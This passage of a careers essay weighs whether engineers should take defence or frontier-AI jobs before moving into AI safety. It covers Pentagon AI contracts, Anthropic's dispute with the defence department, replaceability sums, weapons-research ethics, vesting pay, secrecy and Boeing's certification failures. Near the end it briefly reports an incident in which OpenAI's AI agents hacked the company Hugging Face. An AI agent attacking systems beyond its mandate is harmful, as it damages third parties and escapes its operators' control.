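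Reuters notes that the military uses classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, among other things. The systems used for this work are high-stakes and need monitoring after release as much as any drone does. But if Gemini misreads satellite images of snowy roads, the engineers who could fix the fault may never hear about it.

A supplier's remaining influence comes mostly from what it builds beforehand. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training still applies when the model runs on a network they can't see. They can also supply filters that check requests and answers. Control of these safety settings matters so much because a company that must loosen them on request gives up the only safeguard that works when none of its staff are there.

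Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai the day before news of the deal broke, asking the company to refuse all classified work. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz (2026) reports that more than 18 senior staff signed, and that the letter also called for a permanent ethics board, with employees on it, to review military deals. According to The Next Web, one signatory told Bloomberg that management had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

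The letter gathered about a thousand signatures, and Google kept the contract. A former employee told Nolan that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry had also weakened workers' position. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

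### OpenAI and the models that rarely refuse

OpenAI made its own deal for classified work in February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits. OpenAI had publicly supported those limits, so its staff had some reason to expect a different decision. After researchers and customers protested, chief executive Sam Altman called his actions "opportunistic and sloppy" (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026) and said the company would renegotiate parts of the deal.

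OpenAI appears to have kept more control than Google. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, and Bullock thought its published terms gave some kind of guarantee against certain forms of mass domestic surveillance. But he warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that the rest might undermine those assurances.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, September 2026) reported on a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

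Outsiders can't be sure whether OpenAI signed the clause until someone releases the signed text. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate record shows that both parties signed off on a version with the same number on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. However, OpenAI's denial is specific, and the company would be taking a large risk by denying the clause so flatly if it had signed it. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

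A low refusal rate can be a reasonable goal. A bomb disposal team, for example, needs a model that will talk about explosives. But a single rate gives the same weight to refusing a harmless question about fuses as to refusing to help track a journalist. An engineer whose only target is fewer refusals has no reason to distinguish between these, whereas a system safety engineer would start by listing the refusals that control a hazard, protect those, and then reduce the others.

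OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, in November. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) describes an advisory post focused on helping American allies use AI responsibly. That work is quite different from enforcing the limits in the Pentagon contract.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's own purpose had shifted before its dispute with the defence department began. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, while still prohibiting the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account on a court opinion. In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief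 executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and two courts have reached very different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. It only stopped the government from using other powers to punish the company for saying no.

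The second case concerned a parallel designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation already under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

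On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

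Engineers built Claude's refusals to prevent harm, and these restrictions became part of the government's case that the product was a risk, which is uncomfortable for a safety engineer. Other suppliers can see that similar restrictions could be used against them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Employees and applicants would then hear less about what their companies have agreed to or refused.

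Anthropic refused the military only two uses of its AI, though it is sometimes treated as having turned the military down altogether. After Lin's ruling, its spokesperson said it remained focused on working with the government to use AI for national security. Someone who wants nothing to do with war would be mistaken to join Anthropic because of this dispute.

### Companies founded for defence

Helsing and its American counterpart, Anduril, sell to armed forces and have recruited people for military work from the start. Engineers there can weigh the main moral question before they join, which most of Google DeepMind's staff could not do.

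A company that starts in defence can still change what it builds. Helsing, founded in 2021, began with software for aircraft and other equipment made by older companies, then announced its own strike drone, the HX-2, in December 2024. Anduril, founded in 2017, sold surveillance towers for the US border before it moved into attack drones and cruise missiles. An engineer may be glad to help a pilot spot enemy radar but much less willing to work on a strike drone, though both jobs count as defence.

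The human role can shrink too. An operator might approve each of a drone's attacks over a radio link. Once the enemy learns to jam the link, the customer will want the drone to finish the attack alone, and the company will have a good military reason to agree. Each update may look small to the person writing it. MIL-STD-882 at least gives the team a way to notice the change, because software in a more autonomous category needs more safety work.

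Customers change as well. A company can promise to sell only to democracies, but its engineers can't know who will win each country's next election, or which war the buyer will fight with a drone that stays in service for twenty years.

### The case for careful engineers in defence

The Pentagon argues first that the president and the defence secretary should decide, rather than the unelected head of an AI company. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts. The appeals court's majority took much the same view, holding that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. On a practical level, a commander who relies on a model during an operation also needs to know that the supplier's rules won't stop it halfway through.

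Google has its own reasons for agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified projects. It said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It told Axios that it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It can also point to what happened to Anthropic as evidence that a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose far more than one contract.

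Supporters of defence work add that democracies have enemies who are building military AI whether or not Western engineers approve. They argue that if careful people refuse to help, their countries will either fall behind or rely on systems built by people who worry less about mistakes. The Minab strike strengthens this argument in one respect, because better checks on old target data might have saved the children in that school.

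This is a good argument for some jobs. An engineer who finds the hazards in an air defence system, and has the authority to hold up its release, can make it less likely to shoot down an airliner. They know what the system is for and can see whether it works. The argument is much weaker for a job at a general AI company, where an engineer may improve a model for all its users, never learn what the military did with it, and have no control over the targets, however careful they were about the model.

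The appeal to democracy is also weakest for classified work, because voters can't judge what they aren't allowed to see. Elected legislators could set the limits instead, but so far Congress hasn't. A company can also support the defence of Western democracies without accepting every term their governments propose, as Turner argues in reply to colleagues who cited competition with China. Anthropic tried to do this, and its experience suggests that the position is coherent but expensive, and easier to hold if competitors do the same.

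### What an applicant can check

The contracts are the best place to start. Some are public, including the heavily redacted 2025 documents that The Intercept obtained, and government spending records often show the value and date of others. Applicants should look for amendments as well as new contracts, since Google's classified work came through an amendment. If they can read the terms, it matters whether the restrictions use "shall not" or "should not", and who can change the safety settings. If the terms are secret, applicants should assume that the customer may do anything the law allows.

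Next, they can compare the current usage policy and principles with older versions, which web archives usually keep. This takes an hour and shows which promises the company has already dropped. They can also ask who can change the policy, because a rule that management can delete overnight offers much less protection than one that needs a board vote, advance notice to staff, or a customer's agreement.

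Verbal assurances deserve little weight. According to Turner, senior managers at Google insisted that the company wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and then it signed. The managers may well have believed what they said. An applicant can ask for the relevant commitment in writing, and can learn something if the recruiter is reluctant to provide it.

An applicant should ask whether staff may decline projects, and ask for an example of someone who did. The applicant can also ask how many people declined in the past year, what they worked on afterwards, and whether any of them were promoted. A right to decline can keep an engineer at a weapons maker off a particular missile. It is much less effective at a company with one general-purpose model, because an engineer who refuses the military project may still spend the day improving the model the military uses.

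## How to count the harm and good one hire does

If someone takes a job working on a weapon, or on a model that the military uses, to prepare for later safety work, they are betting that the good they do later will outweigh the harm they do in that job. To judge the bet, they have to estimate how much of the harm would happen without them.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined the job. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) introduces it with Sophie, a charity worker who appears to save ten lives a week. If Sophie turned the job down, the charity would hire the next candidate, who might save nine. Sophie's contribution would then be one life a week.

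MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applies the same reasoning to "morally controversial" careers, in which he includes working for a company involved in the arms industry. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer, does no more damage than the person who would otherwise have the job, and gives much of her salary to good causes. Her choice leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations help. He doesn't defend "reprehensible" careers, such as being a hit man.

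The argument is stronger for donors than for people building career capital. A donor can start giving in the first month, while an engineer who plans to move into AI safety has to wait years before doing any of the good that justifies the job, and may never do it.

In its early days, 80,000 Hours used replaceability to partly defend potentially harmful jobs, and it later apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the argument. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons for doubt. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is probably the best candidate, and so will do more of whatever the job does, including harm. And the person who would have taken the job will work somewhere else, with effects that are hard to trace. Replaceability makes someone's real impact smaller than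 it looks, but the argument doesn't establish how much smaller, and the remaining harm can still be large.

In its review of frontier AI jobs, 80,000 Hours says that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so each extra person probably means more work gets done. Similarly, Christensen points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an extra arms seller can push prices down and let an oppressive regime buy more weapons. An extra engineer likewise makes it slightly cheaper and quicker to staff a weapons programme.

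### A worked sum

The numbers below are invented. Suppose an ordinary engineer in a particular job would do harm H each year. The engineer considering the job is 1.1 times as effective, and so would do 1.1H. If they decline, there is a 30% chance that the job stays empty and a 70% chance that an ordinary engineer takes it.

If the post would have stayed empty, the engineer adds the full 1.1H. If someone ordinary would have filled it, they add only 0.1H. The expected added harm is

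(0.3 × 1.1H) + (0.7 × 0.1H) = 0.4H a year.

That is well below H, but it isn't zero. Three years in the job cost 1.2H.

Now suppose the engineer has a 40% chance of moving into AI safety afterwards. If they move, they work there for ten years, and each year they do 0.3H of good that wouldn't have happened if they had never taken the first job. The expected good is

0.4 × 10 × 0.3H = 1.2H,

which just repays the harm. A small change in the chance of moving is enough to change the answer, and so is a change in the number of years left for safety work.

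| Chance of moving into AI safety | Balance with ten years of safety work | Balance with five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6H | −0.9H |
| 40% | 0 | −0.6H |
| 60% | +0.6H | −0.3H |
| 80% | +1.2H | 0 |

Someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years of their move into safety work would therefore need to be 80% sure of moving. People starting a new job often feel that sure, but whether that confidence is justified depends on how often people like them have actually moved.

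The chance that the post stays empty matters as much. If a replacement is certain, the engineer adds only 0.1H of harm a year, and a 10% chance of moving is enough to offset it over ten years. If the post would certainly stay empty without the engineer, three years in it do 3.3H of harm, which is more than the 3H of good that even an engineer certain to move would do. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire. A candidate could also find out how long the post has been open. For the Manassas job, the citizenship and clearance rules shrink the pool of replacements.

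The sum also assumes that the engineer would have done no good elsewhere in those three years. If they could have started straight away on safety work worth 0.2H a year, the loss from taking the job grows by 0.6H, and the chance of moving has to be 60%.

People who discount the harm because someone else would do it should discount the later good for the same reason. AI safety posts attract many applicants, so suppose there is only a 10% chance that the later post would stay empty, and that the engineer is again 1.1 times as good as the replacement. By the same method, the engineer adds only a fifth of the good the post does. To add 0.3H a year, they would need a post that does 1.5H of good a year, which is 1.5 times the harm the first post does.

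### When the hire does less harm than the replacement

The added harm can also be negative. If a careful engineer did 0.6H of harm a year in the first post, and we would expect 0.7H without them, taking the job would prevent 0.1H a year before they did any safety work.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man named George who is morally opposed to chemical weapons but gets a job offer from a factory that makes them. If George refuses, someone far more zealous will take the job. Williams thought George's deepest commitments still gave him a strong reason to refuse.

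MacAskill accepts this about George, but thinks someone can also take a job they despise and keep their integrity. Friedrich Engels deeply opposed capitalism, yet worked at a capitalist company, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research.

MacAskill uses Oskar Schindler as an example to show that a job in a harmful organisation can reduce harm. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them inefficiently, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for this, although he worked for an appalling organisation.

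An engineer who wants career capital can't copy Schindler's method of doing bad work on purpose. It would teach them little about quality assurance, and a faulty weapon could kill people it wasn't meant to hit. They would have to reduce harm by doing the job well, for example by finding a hazard that the person hired in their place would have missed and getting the design changed. A senior safety engineer may have the authority to do that, but someone who has joined to learn the trade probably won't for the first few years.

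### When safety work helps a product into use

A safer product is easier to approve and sell, and people may use it more. If the fleet's 100 drones fly 500 times each and leave their permitted area once in 20,000 flights, they will escape 2.5 times on average. If an engineer halves the escape rate and the army responds by flying the drones three times as often, the fleet will make 150,000 flights at one escape in 40,000, or 3.75 escapes on average. The people below are then at greater risk, even though each flight is safer. The good or harm done by strikes on the extra flights counts too.

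Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that working on very legible safety problems has little or even negative value for reducing existential risk. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it and so probably won't release a system until someone has solved it. Other problems are so obscure that leaders may release the system anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait while the hidden problems remain.

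This argument is awkward for people who want to bring industrial process skills to AI, because quality assurance deals mostly with problems managers already recognise, such as a missing test or a filter that someone forgot to switch on.

But Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting for a solution, and they often don't. The Pentagon made Maven a long-term programme without first publishing any findings on the Minab school strike. If an organisation will use a system whatever its engineers find, fixing a known fault makes the system safer without bringing it into use sooner. An engineer can ask whether anyone at the company has ever delayed a release because of a safety problem. If someone has, solving such problems may speed up releases. If no one has, the work won't speed them up, but the engineer will also have little power to stop a bad one.

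Safety staff can also improve a company's image without making its products safer. Remmelt argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. A commenter replied that if safety-minded people stayed away, the companies would hire less skilled and less motivated people and still use safety in their publicity almost as effectively. 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Remmelt. In its review of frontier AI jobs, it guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up AI.

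### Good and bad work at the same company

There may be no single sensible value of H for a weapons maker. The commenter who replied seriously to the 2024 Lockheed Martin joke advert thought the company a poor choice for the parody because its jobs vary enormously in what they do, whereas almost any job at a cigarette company helps to sell cigarettes.

The company makes GPS satellites, which bring large economic benefits to the whole world. The satellites also guide bombs. A guided bomb can hit its target with less damage to everything nearby, but that may encourage an air force to bomb more targets.

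Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are another example. If an enemy can't find them, a country can still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither side has to fire first for fear of losing its missiles. The commenter therefore thought making submarines stealthier could be an admirable career. Better submarine detection would have the opposite effect. Navies find submarines with sonar, which the Manassas employer asks applicants to know about, so on this view a candidate should find out what the equipment is for.

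The commenter then objected to the whole exercise. If a thoughtful engineer takes the stealth job, the colleague who would have done it may work on submarine detection or hypersonic missiles instead. If taking a harmless post creates a 40% chance that a colleague fills a harmful post that would otherwise stay empty, the expected harm is 0.4H a year, the same as in the first sum. Taken to its limit, this argument implies that someone's choice of job within the company would hardly matter, because each extra engineer strengthens the whole company.

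That limit is probably too strict. A specialist in quiet propellers can't easily become a specialist in missiles, and programmes have their own budgets and clearances. The objection is more convincing for software engineers, whom a company can reassign within a week. It is also quite convincing for a frontier AI company, where staff who can test a model for one customer can test it for another.

### What eleven experts told 80,000 Hours

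For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable. Eleven replied, all before the organisation's June 2023 review of frontier AI jobs. The question wasn't about weapons, but several respondents directly discussed taking a harmful job to gain skills.

One expert thought that what a junior engineer gains at an AI company for later use probably outweighs the harm they do, even on fairly gloomy views of such work. Another compared one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, and thought the 1/6,000 increase mattered much less than the benefit to safety.

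But a small share of a very large harm can still be large. The Pomona College course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred villagers each have a plate of 100 beans, and each of 100 bandits takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit has taken the equivalent of a whole lunch. Glover concludes that we should count each person's share of the harm as a fraction, not as zero.

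Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 6,000 researchers together raised the chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people by one percentage point. Each researcher's equal share would be

(8,000,000,000 × 0.01) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 13,000 expected deaths.

The expert's conclusion could still be right, because far fewer people work on AI safety, so one person's share of that work may be even larger. But the small fraction alone doesn't prove it. Another expert objected to using averages at all, because the best researchers are responsible for a large part of all progress. The people with the most to offer AI safety may therefore do the most harm before they move into it.

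The most pessimistic replies were about time. One expert imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas) and ten years with it. If humanity survives for only five years after AGI arrives, researchers can solve half the problem then. They need ten years before AGI to solve the other half, and anyone who makes AGI arrive sooner shortens that time.

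Even the experts who took a middle position set conditions. One advised against work on the main bottlenecks to AGI, such as making large models cheaper to train, unless it clearly helps alignment or the researcher takes careful precautions. This expert didn't consider learning a lot from the job a good enough reason to do such work, but told students not to worry, because most student projects don't matter very much. So an engineer can learn a lot about AI without doing the work these experts disagree about.

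### How far the good has to exceed the harm

MacAskill later became more cautious. In their 80,000 Hours essay, he and Todd advise against harmful careers by default, even for people who care only about consequences.

They give five reasons against taking a harmful job in order to do good. The work may violate people's rights. It may have hidden harms, such as damaging the reputation of everyone associated with the person or encouraging others to take similar jobs without doing any good later. The person has probably overestimated the benefits, since an option that looks unusually good is often one they have misjudged. Their moral theory may also be wrong, as only 24% of 931 philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Finally, there is often a similar but harmless job that is almost as good.

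The essay also suggests that many people would accept a serious harm if it did about 100 times as much good, though the figure could range from ten to over 1,000 depending on their moral views. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times as much good may be enough. These ratios are for cases where people know how large the harms and benefits are, so real decisions call for more caution.

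The ratio of good to harm in the worked example is far below 100. With a 40% chance of moving, the engineer's expected good equals the harm. Even if they were certain to move, they would do 3H of good and 1.2H of harm, a ratio of 2.5. By comparison, Todd and MacAskill estimate that someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity does more than 50 times as much good as harm, and they don't think even that clearly settles the question.

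So the engineer has to rely on the lower threshold for side effects. Their plan doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt, since they would learn as much hazard analysis if the missile were never fired. But in the essay, it also matters whether one group is exploiting another, whether the arrangement is unjust, and whether the people who suffer have consented, which the children in Minab had not.

The essay lists weapons development among the jobs whose harms are probably too great, although the list isn't based on thorough research. Todd and MacAskill are less definite about national security, where a person may do serious harm but may also be able to prevent a lot of it. That exception is more useful to someone who wants to shape military AI policy than to someone who wants to practise quality assurance.

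### The case for refusing whatever others do

Some people consider the sum of harm and good irrelevant to whether they should take a job. 80,000 Hours says that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim a moment earlier, even though the victim dies either way.

But most people make exceptions. In another of Williams's cases, a soldier is about to kill 20 villagers, but offers to spare 19 if a traveller called Jim kills one. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism think Jim may do it. Christensen contrasts this with a version by Victor Tadros, in which the soldier will kill only one villager, and Jim can do it instead in return for some jellybeans. The villager is no worse off, but Jim's act is surely wrong. An engineer who joins a weapons maker hopes to be like Jim in the original case. If they learn a lot but never move into AI safety, they are like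 Jim in Tadros's version, who does harm only for his own benefit.

Christensen suggests that selling arms to oppressive regimes is wrong because the seller treats other people's misfortune as a chance to gain. A funeral director also profits from a death, but does so by helping the bereaved. Safety engineers could say they are closer to the funeral director, because they are paid to prevent accidents. This is fair if accidents are what worry them, but less convincing if they believe the weapon does the most harm when it works as intended.

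Forge (2014) argues in *The Case Against Weapons Research* that research to design new or improved weapons is wrong, and that defence and deterrence don't justify it. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge also argues that engineers share responsibility for how people use what they design, and that no weapon is inherently defensive. On this view, an engineer who worked on air defence instead of missiles would still face the same objection.

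Forge says that the duty not to provide the means to harm isn't absolute. In Philosophy Now, he endorses refusing war research under any circumstances, but then asks about a nuclear scientist in a country that a powerful nuclear-armed state has branded a pariah. Many people would hesitate to tell that scientist to refuse. Engineers in Ukraine might ask for the same understanding, but few people could claim it for a job they took mainly to improve their CV.

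People may also have reason to refuse a job because others like them are likely to make the same choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith thinks it can be right to work at an organisation that does more harm than good if one's own work does good. But he notes that some theories of rational choice tell people to consider everyone whose decision is likely to match theirs. If 50 careful engineers each take a harmful post because someone else would fill it, they may all be wrong, since the employer might struggle to replace all 50.

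In the worked example, suppose that a shared refusal raised the chance of the post staying empty from 30% to 60%. Each engineer who took the job would then be responsible for 0.7H of added harm a year, and would need a 70% chance of moving into AI safety to offset it. A shared refusal could plausibly have that effect on a frontier company's safety team, which recruits from a small group of people who worry about AI, but it would have little effect on Lockheed Martin.

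## How pay, secrecy and career ties limit independent judgement

Taking an industry or defence job in the hope of doing safety work later depends on the engineer noticing if the job turns out to be a mistake, and then leaving. This requires independence, meaning the ability to reach, state and act on a safety judgement that the employer would not like. Most of the pressures that weaken independence are ordinary features of a good job, such as generous pay and colleagues the engineer respects.

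### Pay that rewards staying

Frontier AI companies pay technical staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. In a hypothetical example, an engineer gets a grant worth $800,000 over four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments.

| Month of leaving | Shares kept | Shares given up |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $0 | $800,000 |
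| 12 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 24 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 36 | $600,000 | $200,000 |

An engineer who loses faith in the company in month 11 can earn $200,000 in shares by keeping quiet for one more month. After that, each extra month is worth about $16,700. If the shares double in value by month 24, leaving then forfeits $800,000 instead of $400,000, so the incentive to stay is strongest at the fastest-growing companies. Many employers also add a new grant every year. If the engineer's employer adds $200,000 a year, with each grant vesting over four years, the engineer will eventually always have between $300,000 and $500,000 in unvested shares to lose.

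The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped the waiting period before new staff's equity starts to vest. New staff no longer lose all their equity if they leave just before that period ends, but anyone who leaves still gives up equity that hasn't vested. 80,000 Hours says that some people at frontier companies don't leave as soon as they think they should, and calls this effect "golden handcuffs".

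Money can also change what people believe. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman assigned volunteers to a side in the sale of a company and asked them what the company was worth. The volunteers favoured their own side even in private judgements where they had a clear incentive to be accurate, so they seem to have believed their own biased figures. An engineer has much more at stake than a volunteer in a short experiment, but also has years to notice their own bias.

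Older weapons makers exert less of this pressure. They often pay programmers less than large technology companies do, and mostly in salary, so someone who resigns gives up future pay but not a large block of shares. Their engineers are more likely to stay for the pension, or because the town has only one large employer. Newer defence firms such as Anduril do offer equity.

### What a leaver may say

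Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. While the terms applied, outsiders could not tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were content or because they had signed. The silence of staff who left before 2024 was therefore poor evidence that they had few complaints.

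An AI company can still ask staff to keep its secrets, and it can offer departing staff extra money not to criticise it, but US law limits what these agreements can cover. Companies can't use them to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. California bars employers from using separation agreements to hide unlawful acts in the workplace.

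All these exceptions concern lawbreaking. An engineer who thinks a release is legal but reckless has much less protection, and most of what worries people about advanced AI is legal. Before accepting a job, an applicant can ask for the exit paperwork as well as the employment contract, and check whether the company can cancel vested shares or stop former staff from selling them.

### Secrecy

A security clearance comes with a lifelong promise to protect classified information. People who have worked with the Pentagon's information, including contractors, must also submit writing about that work for review before publishing it. The courts enforce such promises strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without a review. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made him hand over the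 profits.

Secrecy rules are justified, since an accurate list of a weapon's hazards would help an enemy defeat it. But they make it hard for an engineer to get a second opinion. Someone who suspects that a hazard analysis is wrong can't describe it to a friend at another company. If a manager says another team has dealt with the problem, the engineer may not have permission to check.

Secrecy also weakens the case for taking the job to build career capital. AI safety employers rely on first-hand knowledge of a candidate's work, and an engineer from a classified programme may be unable to show them any. Even unclassified work can be restricted, because US export rules generally treat showing a foreigner detailed technical data about a weapon as an export. An American engineer couldn't bring such a document to an interview at the UK AI Security Institute without permission. Engineers could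 instead write a hazard analysis of an invented system, and ask early on which parts of their work they may describe.

The security clearance is another reason to stay. Someone who spends more than two years outside cleared work usually needs a new investigation to regain the clearance, so an engineer who leaves to try AI safety research has about two years to return easily.

Frontier AI companies have fewer legal powers over secrets than governments, but they can fire people. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI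 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the three to the investigation of a summer incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute, because the best evidence is probably the sensitive information at issue. The three said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI described a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both accounts could be partly right. If staff don't know which outside collaboration counts as a breach, the cautious ones will stop talking to outsiders even when it is allowed. A company that wants to avoid this can write down what safety staff may share and with whom.

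### Colleagues

People tend to move towards the views of those they work with. Suppose an engineer arrives believing that advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while their colleagues' average is 5%. If the engineer closes 3% of the gap each month, their estimate after three years will be

5 + 15 × 0.97^36 ≈ 10%.

The engineer's estimate has halved, but it moved by less than half a percentage point each month, so they might not remember changing their mind.

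Some people warned 80,000 Hours against working at frontier AI companies for this reason. The organisation thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously, and points out that colleagues may have good arguments. In the example, 10% may be closer to the truth than 20%. An engineer can test whether good arguments changed their mind by writing down their estimate and their reasons before they start. If the estimate has changed a year later, they should be able to name the argument or evidence that changed it.

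Secrecy strengthens the effect by reducing the number of people whose opinions seem to count. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled in *Secrets* (2002) that he warned Henry Kissinger about this in 1968. He said that people with access to secret reports soon find it hard to learn from anyone without access, because they keep thinking about what that person doesn't know. An engineer on a classified programme could dismiss a critic of autonomous weapons in the same way, even when the criticism doesn't depend on secret information.

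Independent judgement also has little effect if nobody acts on it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry who try to make AI fair, safe or accountable. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. Awareness of this work had grown and companies had made it more routine, but the people doing it often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Interviews were the most common method and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so the review is good evidence that lack of training and support is a common complaint, but weaker evidence about what causes it.

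### Boeing's safety approvals

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. These employees know the design better than a visiting inspector would. But the manufacturer pays and promotes them, and for the 737 MAX, Boeing also chose and managed them.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX cited an internal company survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39% reported feeling "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that the pressure changed any particular decision.

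The committee also described a simulator test involving MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. When MCAS activated unexpectedly, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

Adding more reviewers may not fix this, because two reviewers whose pay depends on the same manager can fail together, like the drone's two channels.

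Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it and assign its own safety advisers to them. Manufacturers face fines if their managers interfere. The FAA also can't hand over certain decisions about new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions, including how quickly pilots will react.

An expert panel that reviewed Boeing in 2024 found that reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through employees' pay and layoff rankings. In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It began to return some of that work in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

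An applicant for a safety job can ask who sets the pay of the person who signs off, as the panel's finding suggests. If it is the manager responsible for delivering the product on time, a written right to object protects independent judgement less than it seems to.

### The next job

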